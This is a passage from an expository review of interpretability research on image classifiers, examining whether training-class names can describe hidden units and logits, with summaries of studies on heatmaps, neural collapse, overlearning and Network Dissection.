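Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, show that if δ is added to one feature's weight for every class, each class heatmap changes by δ times that feature's activation map. Setting δ to −1 for text would remove text from all three heatmaps in the example, and setting it to 4 would make text count for more than fur in the dog heatmap. Subtracting 3 from every weight in the table would turn the dog row into (−1, −3, −3, −2). A dog heatmap that keeps only positive evidence would then be blank, although the network would still give every photograph the same probabilities as before. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the effect by making all of a classifier's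 scores depend strongly on the units in one corner of its final pooling layer, which can radically alter a Grad-CAM heatmap without changing the probabilities.

To fix this, Oh and Noh train a second set of output weights to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. They test heatmaps by keeping only the highlighted part of the image and measuring how far the class score drops. On VGG-16 with photographs of cars, the new weights reduced the average drop from 56.10% to 9.96% for Grad-CAM but increased it from 31.45% to 43.58% for the older method CAM. The classifier also doesn't use these weights to choose its label, so it is doubtful how far the heatmaps explain the original decision. Comparing two logits, as Visser and colleagues did, is simpler because the text weight cancels (1 − 1 = 0).

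This suggests a good objection to the sharing argument, which is that a feature can be described by its effects on all the classes relative to one another. These effects form a profile of up to K − 1 numbers, which is a lot of detail with 1,000 classes, and two features with the same profile are interchangeable as far as the decision goes. But the profile doesn't show what activates a feature. Suppose the example had a fifth feature, for floppy ears, with weights of 2 for dog, 2 for sheep and 0 for car. Its profile would be identical to that of fur, but the two features would respond to different photographs, and someone predicting the network's output on a new photograph would need to know which was which.

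### Parts, textures and backgrounds

The grass unit has a nonzero weight only for sheep, so a class-focused method labels it "sheep". That label correctly describes the unit's effect on the output but is misleading about what activates it. An empty lawn, with activations (0, 0, 1, 0), gets a 57.6% probability of "sheep". A dog on the lawn, with activations (1, 0, 1, 0), gets 70.5% for "sheep" and 25.9% for "dog". Someone who took the unit for a sheep detector would conclude that it was responding to something sheep-like in the dog, and might look for it in the coat or the ears.

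Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a data set that led a network to confuse digits with background textures almost completely. They placed handwritten digits on textured backgrounds, using one type of texture for each digit in training and pairing textures and digits at random in the test. A ResNet with no training errors got 87.83% of the test images wrong, close to the roughly 90% expected from guessing. Any class-focused method would give the name "seven" to a unit in this network that responded to, say, the texture behind the sevens.

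A layer may also contain backgrounds that don't show up in any class score. In the preprint *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, independent researcher Shu (2026) traced single channels (activation maps) of the deepest layer back to the pixels in four convolutional networks. The picture recovered from a single channel kept the layout of the whole scene. Shu then separately summed the channels with positive weights for a class and those with negative weights. Both sums contained the object and its background in similar proportions, but their total was concentrated on the object. For example, if a channel with a weight of +1 and another with a weight of −1 carry a background lawn equally strongly, the lawn cancels out of the logit.

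The cancellation is arithmetically plausible, but these pictures don't establish how much of the scene any one channel holds. The backward pass uses derivatives computed on the same photograph, so part of the scene may come from the rest of the network and not from the channel. Shu also trained the correction steps to reproduce the photograph.

Combining class names can still leave a feature ambiguous. Grass could be described as whatever counts for sheep but not for dog. But sheep differ from dogs in their wool, faces, usual surroundings and much else, so even a reader who knows both animals could not tell which difference is meant. A longer class list would help more, as ImageNet's class for car wheels does for wheels, but the network would have to be trained on that list, which would make it a different network.

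### Units that signal an absence

A heatmap can only colour what is in the picture. In the example, a photograph with fur and no wheel gets 46.8% for dog. Adding a wheel gives (1, 1, 0, 0) and makes all three logits 2, so dog falls to 33.3%. The first photograph's dog score therefore depends partly on the missing wheel, which a heatmap cannot mark.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) systematically studies units that encode the absence of a concept. By the paper's definition, a unit does this for a given image if adding the concept to that image lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit can combine a negative weight from a detector for the concept with a source of positive activation, such as another concept or a constant. For example, a unit with a positive weight from a fur detector and a negative weight from a detector for a certain kind of snout will be most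 active for fur without that snout.

They propose two changes to standard methods. The first is to compute a class's heatmap on images of other classes, where the suppressing concept is likely to appear, and look for negative regions. The second is to search for the image patches that activate a unit least, instead of the usual search for those that activate it most.

One small network had to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. Its output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a detector for red and blue and a negative connection to a detector for green. On images without a green pixel, Integrated Gradients marked the red and blue pixels but did not show that green mattered. On images with a green pixel, it gave that pixel a negative value for the same output.

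For networks trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the final layer before the classifier. They pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a corner of each image and measured the activation again, averaged over all units:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Units significantly suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 512 of 512 |
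| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 2,036 of 2,048 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | 615 of 768 |

The last column compares the least activating patches with random ones. For the vision transformer, Hesse and colleagues used the lowest value among the patch vectors, because the class token hardly changed when anything was pasted into a corner. This makes the vision transformer's result weaker evidence about the network's output.

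The definition is also easy to satisfy. Almost any unit with negative weights will have some pattern that lowers its activation, so figures close to 100% are less surprising than they look. The patterns that suppress a unit are more informative. In the examples Hesse and colleagues looked at, a channel that mattered for one class often responded to that class and was suppressed by a similar one. Border collies and Leonbergers were one such pair.

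But if the unit encodes "Border collie and not Leonberger", class names describe it perfectly well. The method that found the suppression also relies on classes, since it examines the logit of one class on images of the others. This is a strong objection to the claim that class names cannot describe absence. Hesse and colleagues most clearly show a limit of heatmaps drawn only on images of the class in question.

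Even so, the thing whose absence a network uses as evidence need not belong to any class. Hesse and colleagues trained networks to sort skin lesions into benign and malignant, with a colourful sticker in every benign training image and none in the malignant ones. On images without stickers, the resulting network called nearly everything malignant and was right 51% of the time. The standard correction penalises the network for using the sticker as evidence for "benign", and this raised accuracy to 77%. But when the researchers put stickers on the malignant images instead, the corrected network recognised only 17% of them, because it still treated the absence of a sticker as a sign of malignancy. Penalising that as well raised recognition of these images to 43% and accuracy without stickers to 81%, the latter matching a network trained without the bias. At 43%, the network probably still depends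 somewhat on the sticker's absence. An auditor who had only the words "benign" and "malignant" could not have said what was wrong, because neither word names a sticker.

In the example network, the dog logit doesn't depend on wheels, since its weight for them is 0. Even a dog heatmap drawn on pictures of cars would leave the wheels blank. Wheels lower the probability of "dog" only by raising the car logit, so finding their effect requires comparing the two logits.

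### Changing the picture while the logits stay fixed

Jacobsen and colleagues also tested how much of a picture the logits determine. They built a network in which every step is reversible, so its output has as many numbers as the picture, and the picture can be recovered exactly from them. For ImageNet, they used 1,000 of these numbers as logits. They called the rest, which the classifier did not use, nuisance variables. The network misclassified 29.5% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

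Jacobsen and colleagues then combined the logits from one picture with the nuisance variables from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, yet the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 logits as the first. They report that they could attach almost any content to any set of logits in this way. A separate classifier trained on the nuisance variables alone was even better at naming the class than the logits were, so these unused variables contained plenty of information about the class.

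Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152, which, unlike a reversible network, does not have to keep all the information in its input. They adjusted the pixels of one image until its logits approximately matched those of another. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a method that needs no gradients to generate images for 77 ImageNet classes. These images differed greatly from a reference image in their pixels but kept a substantial part of the class unit's activation, which is a looser standard than matching all 1,000 logits. Bradshaw also describes earlier work by Li and Short, who replaced the part of an image that lies in a network's null space. People could no longer recognise the image, but the network classified it as before.

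Logits can contain more than the class. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* trained a generator to reconstruct images from the logits of ResNet-152. Similar logits gave similar reconstructions, and adding noise to the logits changed the content of the picture, while the generator's own random input mostly affected pose and location. The generator had learned what natural images look like, and could use this to fill in a good deal. So for ordinary photographs, the full set of logits is quite informative about what is in the picture, but the constructed images show that this isn't true of all images.

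### Whether anything matters that never reaches the output

Information that never reaches the output is largely irrelevant to explaining why one fixed network gave one photograph its label. In the example, text can't explain any label, so the explanation is better without it.

How much a model's output reveals depends on what counts as the output, though. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested three vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They showed the models scenes with three to ten simple objects and asked for a one-word answer to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes could read almost every property of the scene from the hidden layers. The logits, or scores, for "yes" and "no" mainly revealed things that alter the answer, such as added noise. As the researchers included more of the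 highest logits, the probes could also recover the sphere's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned, and to some extent the other objects. The models may not have used these properties to answer, but the researchers are worried about privacy, and somebody with access to the logits could read the properties either way.

The objection is weakest when people reuse a network, which usually means keeping its hidden layers and training new output weights for new classes. In the example, a new class "road sign" could have the weights (0, 0, 0, 3), and text would then affect the probabilities. Experiments with real networks suggest that new classes often need information the old ones didn't. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) found that a classifier's later layers compress its representations, and that probes trained on those layers to recognise ten unfamiliar classes did worse than probes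 trained on earlier layers. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) found that this effect always appeared in networks trained on the small images of CIFAR, but was much weaker in networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes at higher resolution. More classes and more varied training images also reduced it.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, connect the loss of information in hidden layers to neural collapse. Across the layers of a VGG17 network, stronger collapse was associated with worse performance on new classes (a correlation of −0.60) and with better detection of unfamiliar inputs (0.77). Depth could explain part of both correlations, since later layers tend to be more collapsed. Harun and colleagues also intervened by adding a training penalty that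 keeps hidden vectors apart, which they report improved transfer to new classes. A collapsed layer may be easy to describe in class names because it has lost information that another task would need.

If a direction of the last hidden vector shifts all the logits equally, or not at all, it does so for every input as long as W stays fixed. No new photograph will therefore make text affect the example's probabilities, so the objection holds for this vector. But in earlier layers, a change that has no effect on familiar images may well affect unfamiliar ones, as with the unit that computes max(0, fur − 3).

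A network can also fail because of information it doesn't use. In another test, Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to the left edge of each handwritten digit, with the pixel's position indicating the class. A ResNet made no errors in training but got 73.80% of the images wrong once the pixel was removed, although the digits were intact. The reversible network got 57.09% wrong. The researchers then retrained the reversible network alongside a second classifier that predicted the class from the nuisance variables, and penalised the network whenever those predictions were correct. This forced more of the information about the digit into the logits, and the error fell to 34.73%. The network had originally failed because it relied on the pixel, which did reach the output, but it improved by using information about the digit that hadn't reached the output before.

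Monitoring systems meant to detect inputs unlike a network's training data often use values that the label doesn't depend on. Harun and colleagues used a score based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The score is about 2.76 for the example's first photograph and 4.76 for the second, so it distinguishes them even though their class probabilities are identical.

*ViM* (2022) uses the last hidden vector, h, on the grounds that it contains information that cannot be recovered from the logits. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the calculation. *ViM* finds the part of h that lies outside the directions in which familiar images mostly vary, multiplies the length of this residual by a constant, and treats the result as the logit of one extra class. The softmax probability of the extra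 class is the warning score. For example, if the class logits are 4, 4 and 2 and the extra logit is 5, the score is 56%.

*ViM* reports that, on a network trained on ImageNet, the residual detected unfamiliar objects from a set called ImageNet-O well, and better than every method based on logits or probabilities. The residual is not quite the same as the null space, because a direction that familiar images rarely use may still affect the logits. A score based on the null space of W did worse than the residual on both test sets. The comparison therefore supports using information beyond the logits more than it supports using only the directions that don't affect them.

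## Evidence that networks represent more than their labels

A hidden layer can represent information that class names can't describe, but trained networks don't necessarily do so. To find out whether they do, researchers have looked in hidden layers for information that the training labels didn't include.

### Objects in a network trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a convolutional network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The labels did not mention any of the objects in the photographs. The researchers compared this network with one of the same architecture trained on 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet's 1,000 object classes.

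The researchers first tested which objects the scene network needed. Starting with photographs in which people had outlined every object, they deleted the objects one by one, always choosing the one that mattered least to the correct scene's score, until the network got the scene wrong. In bedrooms, the bed remained at the end in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. In bookstores, the bookcase remained in 96%.

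To find out whether single units respond to objects, Zhou and colleagues ran 200,000 images through the network and picked out those that activated each unit most strongly. They found the region each unit responded to by moving an 11-by-11-pixel patch over each of these images and recording where it changed the unit's activation. Online workers then looked at the unit's 60 strongest images, cropped to that region. They described the common theme in their own words and marked any images that didn't fit. The unit's precision was the share of images that did fit.

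About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, while 115 did not detect objects. Each lamp unit responded most to a different type of lamp. The scene network had more units that detected objects than the network trained on objects did.

Some objects had many units and others had none. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a set of annotated scenes, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the best single clue. Although "bed" is not one of the network's training labels, a bed is excellent evidence for "bedroom", so training on scene labels encourages the network to detect beds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that scene names describe the layer poorly, but not that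 the layer keeps information beyond what is needed to predict the scene labels.

Naming a unit after the 60 images that activate it most also ignores how it responds to all the others. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested this on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, using the 721,536 images that it classified correctly. One hidden unit looked like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies, because 59 of its top 60 images showed one. But the set contained 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 included only about 5% of them, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. At the activation threshold that best balanced missed monarchs against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else.

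That last figure sounds worse than it is, because monarchs made up only 0.17% of the images. A unit that responded to every monarch and to 1% of the other images would still respond to about six other images for every monarch. The missed butterflies are a more serious problem for the label.

Gale and colleagues found similar problems with three units that the Network Dissection method had labelled as bus detectors, two of them in networks trained on scenes. On average, images of buses activated these units more than other images did, but no unit reached the 75% precision that Zhou and colleagues required.

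Gale and colleagues suggest that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature more common in monarchs than in other classes. If they are right, "object detector" is too strong a term for such units. But "monarch butterfly" is a training class of AlexNet, so this is also a case of a class name misdescribing a hidden unit.

### Race and identity in a gender classifier

A stronger test is whether a hidden layer contains information with no obvious use for predicting the labels. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small convolutional network to predict gender from 50-by-50-pixel photographs of faces, then tried to infer race from its last hidden layer, which has 64 units. Gender and race were almost unrelated in these photographs, with a Cramér's V of 0.035 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

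They ran a separate set of faces with known races through the trained gender classifier and kept only the 64 numbers it produced for each face. They then trained a second network, with two hidden layers, to predict race from these numbers and tested it on new faces. It was right 62.18% of the time, compared with 42.52% for always guessing the most common race. With another gender classifier, trained on photographs of 500 people, the same procedure identified the person 33.65% of the time, compared with 1.42% for guessing.

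Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and then tested them on faces of four races:

| Faces used to train the gender classifier | Accuracy of inferring race |
|---|---|
| All races | 62.18% |
| White only | 61.95% |
| Black only | 61.99% |
| Asian only | 60.85% |
| Indian only | 60.81% |
| Guessing the most common race | 42.52% |

The last four classifiers were trained on images in which race did not vary, so those images can't have taught them to tell races apart. The second network must have learned to do that from its own labelled faces, using features that the classifier already computed.

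Song and Shmatikov compared their results with guessing, but they did not run the same test on an untrained network. A dark image and a bright one will usually produce different values in an untrained layer, and a second network might be able to infer skin tone from those values. The nearly identical results for all five gender classifiers fit this explanation about as well as they fit the idea that each classifier had learned general facial features. The experiment therefore shows that race could be decoded from the last layer, but it doesn't establish that training put that information there.

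A different experiment in the same paper comes closest to such a control. Song and Shmatikov took the convolutional layers of a trained gender classifier, added new layers on top, and trained the whole network to predict race or identity from a small set of new photographs. They compared it with a network trained on the same photographs from random weights. Starting with the gender classifier's layers improved accuracy for identity by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the number of photographs, and for race by 0.25 to 4.7 points. Training for gender apparently produced features that help tell people apart, though the evidence for race is weaker. But the new training also changed the old layers, so these gains don't measure what the layers contained beforehand.

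The paper's most striking result comes from a classifier that only had to tell indoor from outdoor scenes. From its last hidden layer, the second network inferred which of 365 types of scene a photograph showed with 31.03% accuracy, compared with 1.37% for guessing. But the classifier's early layers came from a network already trained on ImageNet, so much of their detail may have come from learning ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The data set also had 200 photographs of each type, so a single guess should be right only 0.27% of the time. The reported 1.37% is five times that, which suggests both figures may count a prediction as correct if any of five guesses is right.

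Song and Shmatikov call this effect overlearning and argue that it may be intrinsic to some tasks, meaning that a network can't learn them without also learning the extra information. They tested this by penalising the classifier during training whenever a second network could infer the unwanted attribute. The accuracy of inferring race fell from 62.18% to 53.28%, still well above guessing, while the accuracy for gender hardly changed. A further step designed to undo the penalty's effect raised the accuracy for race to 59.38%.

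For scenes, however, the classifier evidently did not need most of what its last layer revealed about the type of scene. A different penalty, which also limits how much the layer retains about the photograph in general, reduced the accuracy of inferring the type of scene from 31.03% to 2.29%. The attempt to undo this raised it only to 3.10%. Yet the classifier still told indoor from outdoor scenes 89.82% of the time, down from 91.41%.

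### Suppressed features and neural collapse

Ordinary training may remove some of the information a classifier doesn't need, even without any extra penalty. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with synthetic images, training made irrelevant properties less decodable but didn't erase them. A trained layer can therefore still predict an irrelevant property better than chance, though less accurately than before training.

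The race information in the gender classifier could be a remnant of this kind. If so, it isn't evidence that networks learn concepts beyond their labels, because the network didn't learn it. The privacy concern remains, since the layer reveals a person's race whether or not training put the information there.

How strongly a layer represents a feature depends on more than the feature's usefulness for the task. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used similar images in its vision experiments, with ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes. Complexity and learning order also matter, as the paper's title indicates, so training has not necessarily suppressed a feature that is weakly represented.

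If training weakens everything that doesn't help to predict the label, enough training might leave only what does. The best evidence for this is neural collapse, in which the last hidden vectors of a class cluster around their average. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* observed it in networks that kept training after they classified every training image correctly, a stage it calls the terminal phase. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how the classifier's weights for each class also line up with that class's average. If the ten-animal classifier had fully collapsed, no predictor could determine from the last hidden vector of a dog's training photograph whether the dog was standing on grass.

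However, collapse can be partial. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that it begins before the terminal phase and continues gradually through it. Collapse may also be confined to the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, did not collapse on test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It also reports that in several settings, more collapse on the training images accompanied worse results on the test images. Other researchers have found that collapse carries over to test images and even to new classes, so the question is not settled.

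Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for information that survives in the training images themselves. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane and dog, automobile and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, and deer and truck. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it had collapsed by the usual measures. One of these measures is

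NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

C is the number of classes, Σ_W describes how far the vectors spread around their own class average, and Σ_B describes how far the class averages spread around the overall average. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which serves here as division by Σ_B. The trace, Tr, sums the result over all directions. NC₁ approaches zero as the vectors in each class get closer together.

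NC₁ can be low even when a layer clearly distinguishes the groups within a class. Suppose that the last hidden layer has only one unit and there are two merged classes, one of cats and ships and the other of deer and trucks. All cats produce the value 9.9 and all ships 10.1, so their class has an average of 10. All deer produce −9.9 and all trucks −10.1, so theirs has an average of −10. The variance within each class is 0.01 and the variance of the two averages is 100, so NC₁ = ½ × 0.01/100 = 0.00005. By this measure the classes have almost completely collapsed, but checking whether the value is above or below 10 still separates every ship from every cat.

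With more units, NC₁ can miss even large differences. The pseudo-inverse of Σ_B is zero in every direction in which the class averages don't differ, so NC₁ doesn't include any spread in those directions, and a large distance between cats and ships there would not raise it. Yang and colleagues also measured the distances between vectors and found that the two halves of each pair had moved close together but remained further apart than images of the same original class.

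To test how much information about the original classes remained, Yang and colleagues reduced the hidden vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together. A clustering algorithm then divided the points in each merged class into two groups without using the original labels, giving ten groups in total. With these groups as labels, they trained a linear classifier on the frozen hidden vectors and tested it on new images. It identified the original class correctly more than 93% of the time, about as accurately as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. The separation within the merged classes persisted after 1,000 rounds of training.

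Yang and colleagues did use some knowledge of the original classes. They told the algorithm to look for two groups in each pair, and they reported the score for the best match between those groups and the original classes. Choosing the best match can't explain the result, because random groups would still have scored only around 50%.

The kind of labels matters more. A network that has to put cats and ships in one class probably needs to detect each of them separately, because they look nothing alike. The distinction it kept was therefore useful for the task, just as detecting a bed is useful for recognizing a bedroom. Yang and colleagues also tried more natural groups, the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, each made up of five related classes. The network kept only some of the distinctions within these groups. In one group of vehicles, the hidden vectors of bicycles and motorcycles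 were mixed together but separate from those of buses, pickup trucks and trains. Those of crabs and lobsters were also mixed together. When the researchers merged the same classes at random, the original classes were much easier to separate. With the natural groups, the network had lost more of the distinctions between things that look alike, which help least in predicting a coarse label.

The effect appeared in ResNet and in DenseNet, another convolutional network, but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the training settings. Yang and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified network with one hidden layer, trained on four well-separated clusters of inputs that shared two labels. Under certain conditions on the data and the training, gradient descent leaves the hidden vectors of the four clusters separate. So neural collapse doesn't guarantee that a last hidden layer contains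 only class information, though the layer may come close in some networks and for some distinctions.

### How much of the picture reaches the logits

Some of this extra information reaches the logits. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues trained image generators on the logits of three ImageNet classifiers: a standard ResNet-152, a version trained to resist adversarial attacks, and Inception v3. Each generator received the 1,000 logits for a photograph and 120 random numbers, and produced a 64-by-64-pixel image. A second network scored the image on whether it looked natural and matched the logits.

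The reconstructions generally had the right colours, textures and type of background, but often lost the left-right orientation, background details, and the exact positions and number of objects. The reconstruction of a picture of three hockey players, for instance, might show a different number of players. Classifiers usually train on flipped and shifted copies of each image, which would explain why orientation and position were lost. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 images with the originals and preferred those from the attack-resistant ResNet to those from the standard one 76.5% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that two networks with the same classes and architecture can pass on different amounts of detail.

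Some of the detail may come from what the generators had learned about natural images, but Teterwak and colleagues also tried images from other sources, including handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Reconstructions of these were much more faithful with the attack-resistant network than with the standard one. Both generators had the same ImageNet training, so the difference probably comes from the logits.

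The reconstructions also lost information that the logits contained. Teterwak and colleagues took photographs that the networks had classified correctly and ran their reconstructions back through the classifier. The attack-resistant network gave the reconstruction the same class as the original photograph only 54% of the time, and the standard network did so 49.3% of the time. The logits had contained the predicted class exactly, since it is the one with the highest score. A reconstruction is therefore an incomplete and unreliable record of what the logits contain.

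In the attack-resistant network, making a photograph brighter or darker shifted all the logits together, by an amount that depended on the change in brightness. This shift could serve as a clue to the brightness, but softmax cancels it, so it can't be recovered from the class probabilities alone.

This evidence concerns the numerical values of the logits, which contain much more information than the class names. Naming one class out of 1,000 conveys at most about ten bits of information, whereas the logits are 1,000 separate numbers, and a decoder trained on many examples can use small differences between them. For example, a classifier might label two photographs "golden retriever" with near certainty, but produce a logit for "lawn mower" of 1.5 for one and 0.2 for the other. A decoder might have learned that this difference usually goes with grass. A person can't learn about the grass from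 the label, and a list of the top five classes might not help either. Class names are therefore not necessarily a good description of the detail in the logits.

Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how this changes with the number of logits available. They asked three vision-language models about 2,400 computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with different types of noise added, such as motion blur. The table gives the accuracy of their linear probes for one of the models, LLaVA-7B, averaged equally over the possible answers. L is the number of layers in a model, which was between 33 and 41 for the three models.

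| What the probe received | Type of noise | Object's colour | Object's shape | Object's material | Object's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 33% | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Best hidden layer | 100% | 81% | 100% | 80% | 85% |
| Top 2 logits | 49% | 14% | 34% | 52% | 55% |
| Logits for all forms of "yes" and "no" | 68% | 41% | 49% | 59% | 65% |
| Top L logits | 83% | 78% | 86% | 67% | 70% |
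| Top 15L logits | 100% | 81% | 100% | 74% | 83% |

From the top two logits, which in practice are those for "yes" and "no", the probes could recover a little about the noise and almost nothing about the object. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the predictions of noise from two logits as highly accurate, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 49% when guessing would give 33%. With a few dozen logits, the probes could recover the colour almost as well as from the hidden layers. They were more accurate for properties mentioned in the question than for others.

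Information about the other objects in the scene was harder to recover. Even from the best hidden layer, accuracy was only 56% to 67% across the three models for two of the four properties the researchers tested, compared with 50% for guessing. Fedzechkina and colleagues call the hidden layers' accuracy near-ceiling for almost every attribute, which overstates it for these two.

Ordinary photographs gave clearer results. The probes had to tell whether a person was present when the question was about something else. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, they were right 94% of the time using the best hidden layer and 50% using the top two logits, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy was 73% with the top 2L logits and 92% with the top 13L.

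Many commercial services show users only the 20 highest logits. When Fedzechkina and colleagues imposed this limit, the probes did worse but still recovered many properties more often than chance. For LLaVA-7B, they identified the colour correctly up to 56% of the time. In a separate test on two of the tasks, as few as 100 examples were enough to train a probe that did better than chance.

These results don't carry over directly to an image classifier with a fixed list of classes. A vision-language model has a logit for every word or piece of a word it can produce, including "blue", "metal" and "large". Some of the colour information may therefore come from the scores for colour words, which the model learned to produce. The ten-animal classifier has no such outputs, so if it represents the colour of the car behind the dog, that colour can only reach the output through small differences in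 its animal scores.

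## Explaining features with a labelled set of outside concepts

A hidden layer can represent things that have no training class, such as beds, faces and backgrounds, so describing it fully requires concepts from outside the training classes. One way is to list concepts, collect images that show each one, and test which concepts match something in the layer. Network Dissection does this for single units. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) and Concept Activation Regions test concepts that a user picks, and Interpretable Basis Decomposition uses a list of concepts to break down a class score.

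### Four senses of "outside"

In the mildest case, a concept is missing from the label list but visible in the training images, as grass is for the ten-animal classifier. All of these methods can test for grass if someone has collected and labelled pictures of it. Most published results are about concepts of this kind.

A concept can also be missing from the training images, as Asian faces were for the gender classifier that Song and Shmatikov trained only on white faces. Network Dissection and TCAV can test such concepts because the pictures they use don't have to come from the training set. But a match then shows only that some existing feature also responds to the new pictures.

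Some concepts are missing from the annotations of the reference set, the images that researchers show the network to explain it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* gives the example of "the corner of a room". Network Dissection can't assign that label if nobody has marked room corners in the images. With TCAV, a user can collect photographs of room corners instead.

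Finally, a feature may match no established name. One unit in GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, responded to white ellipsoids and to jets. A user could collect pictures of both and test them with TCAV, but would first have to notice that they belong together, since none of the methods here would reveal the grouping.

### How Network Dissection labels a unit

*Network Dissection* introduced a reference set called Broden, built from five existing image collections. Gale and colleagues put its size at 60,000 images. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole images. The labels cover 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376, but *Network Dissection* gives the total as 1,197, probably because some words appear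 in more than one category.

The method runs every Broden image through the network and records each unit's activation map. For each unit k, it finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counted over all positions in all images. It then enlarges the maps to the size of the images and marks the pixels above the threshold. This gives a mask Mₖ for each image, which the method compares with the mask L_c of pixels that have the label c:

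IoU = Σ|Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ|Mₖ ∪ L_c|

IoU stands for intersection over union. The numerator counts the pixels in both masks, and the denominator counts the pixels in at least one. Both counts are summed over all images that have some label of the same category as c. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the name of the one with the highest score.

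Suppose a unit has 300 active pixels, a concept covers 500 pixels, and the two share 60. The union has 300 + 500 − 60 = 740 pixels, so the score is 60/740 = 0.081, about twice the cut-off. If no other concept scores higher, this concept becomes the unit's label.

This standard is lenient. Only 20% of the unit's active pixels lie on the concept, and those pixels cover just 12% of it. With 31 shared pixels the score would be 31/769 = 0.0403, and the unit would still get the label even though 90% of its active pixels were outside the concept.

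But chance alone would rarely produce such a score. If 300 pixels are 0.5% of the total, the total is 60,000, and a unit active at random would share about 300 × 500 / 60,000 = 2.5 pixels with the concept. Sharing 60 is 24 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for the method, because the method keeps the best of more than 1,000 concepts, so each unit has many chances to pass.

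The cut-off also has to be low because the activation threshold is so strict. Every Broden image has colour labels, so if a colour covers more than 12.5% of all pixels, a unit that is active on 0.5% of them can't reach 0.04, even if all its active pixels have that colour. A looser threshold would change the labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes two units, one that responded to paintings and one to horses, whose best label with a looser threshold was "brown".

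A unit with a low score for a concept can still be a useful detector of it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a version of the method to a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They used a 1% threshold and a program that automatically outlines 1,825 concepts. One unit scored 0.09 for "airplane", which was not a training class. They then used this unit alone to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes, and it achieved a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else).

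As with the monarch butterfly unit, though, most of the images that this unit picked out would show something other than an airplane. If the unit were equally accurate on airplanes and other images, and every class had the same number of images, it would pick out about 84 other images for each airplane. At least one of the three "bus" units that Gale and colleagues examined had no buses among the 60 ImageNet images that activated it most. The label "bus" is therefore better evidence that a unit tends to respond to buses than that a strong activation indicates a bus.

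### Detectors by layer and by training task

In the original study, people also described the units of an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene. The table shows how many units had a description that raters accepted, grouped by the kind of thing the description named. The last two rows show how often raters approved of the human descriptions and of the Network Dissection labels.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
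|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Materials | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Parts | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
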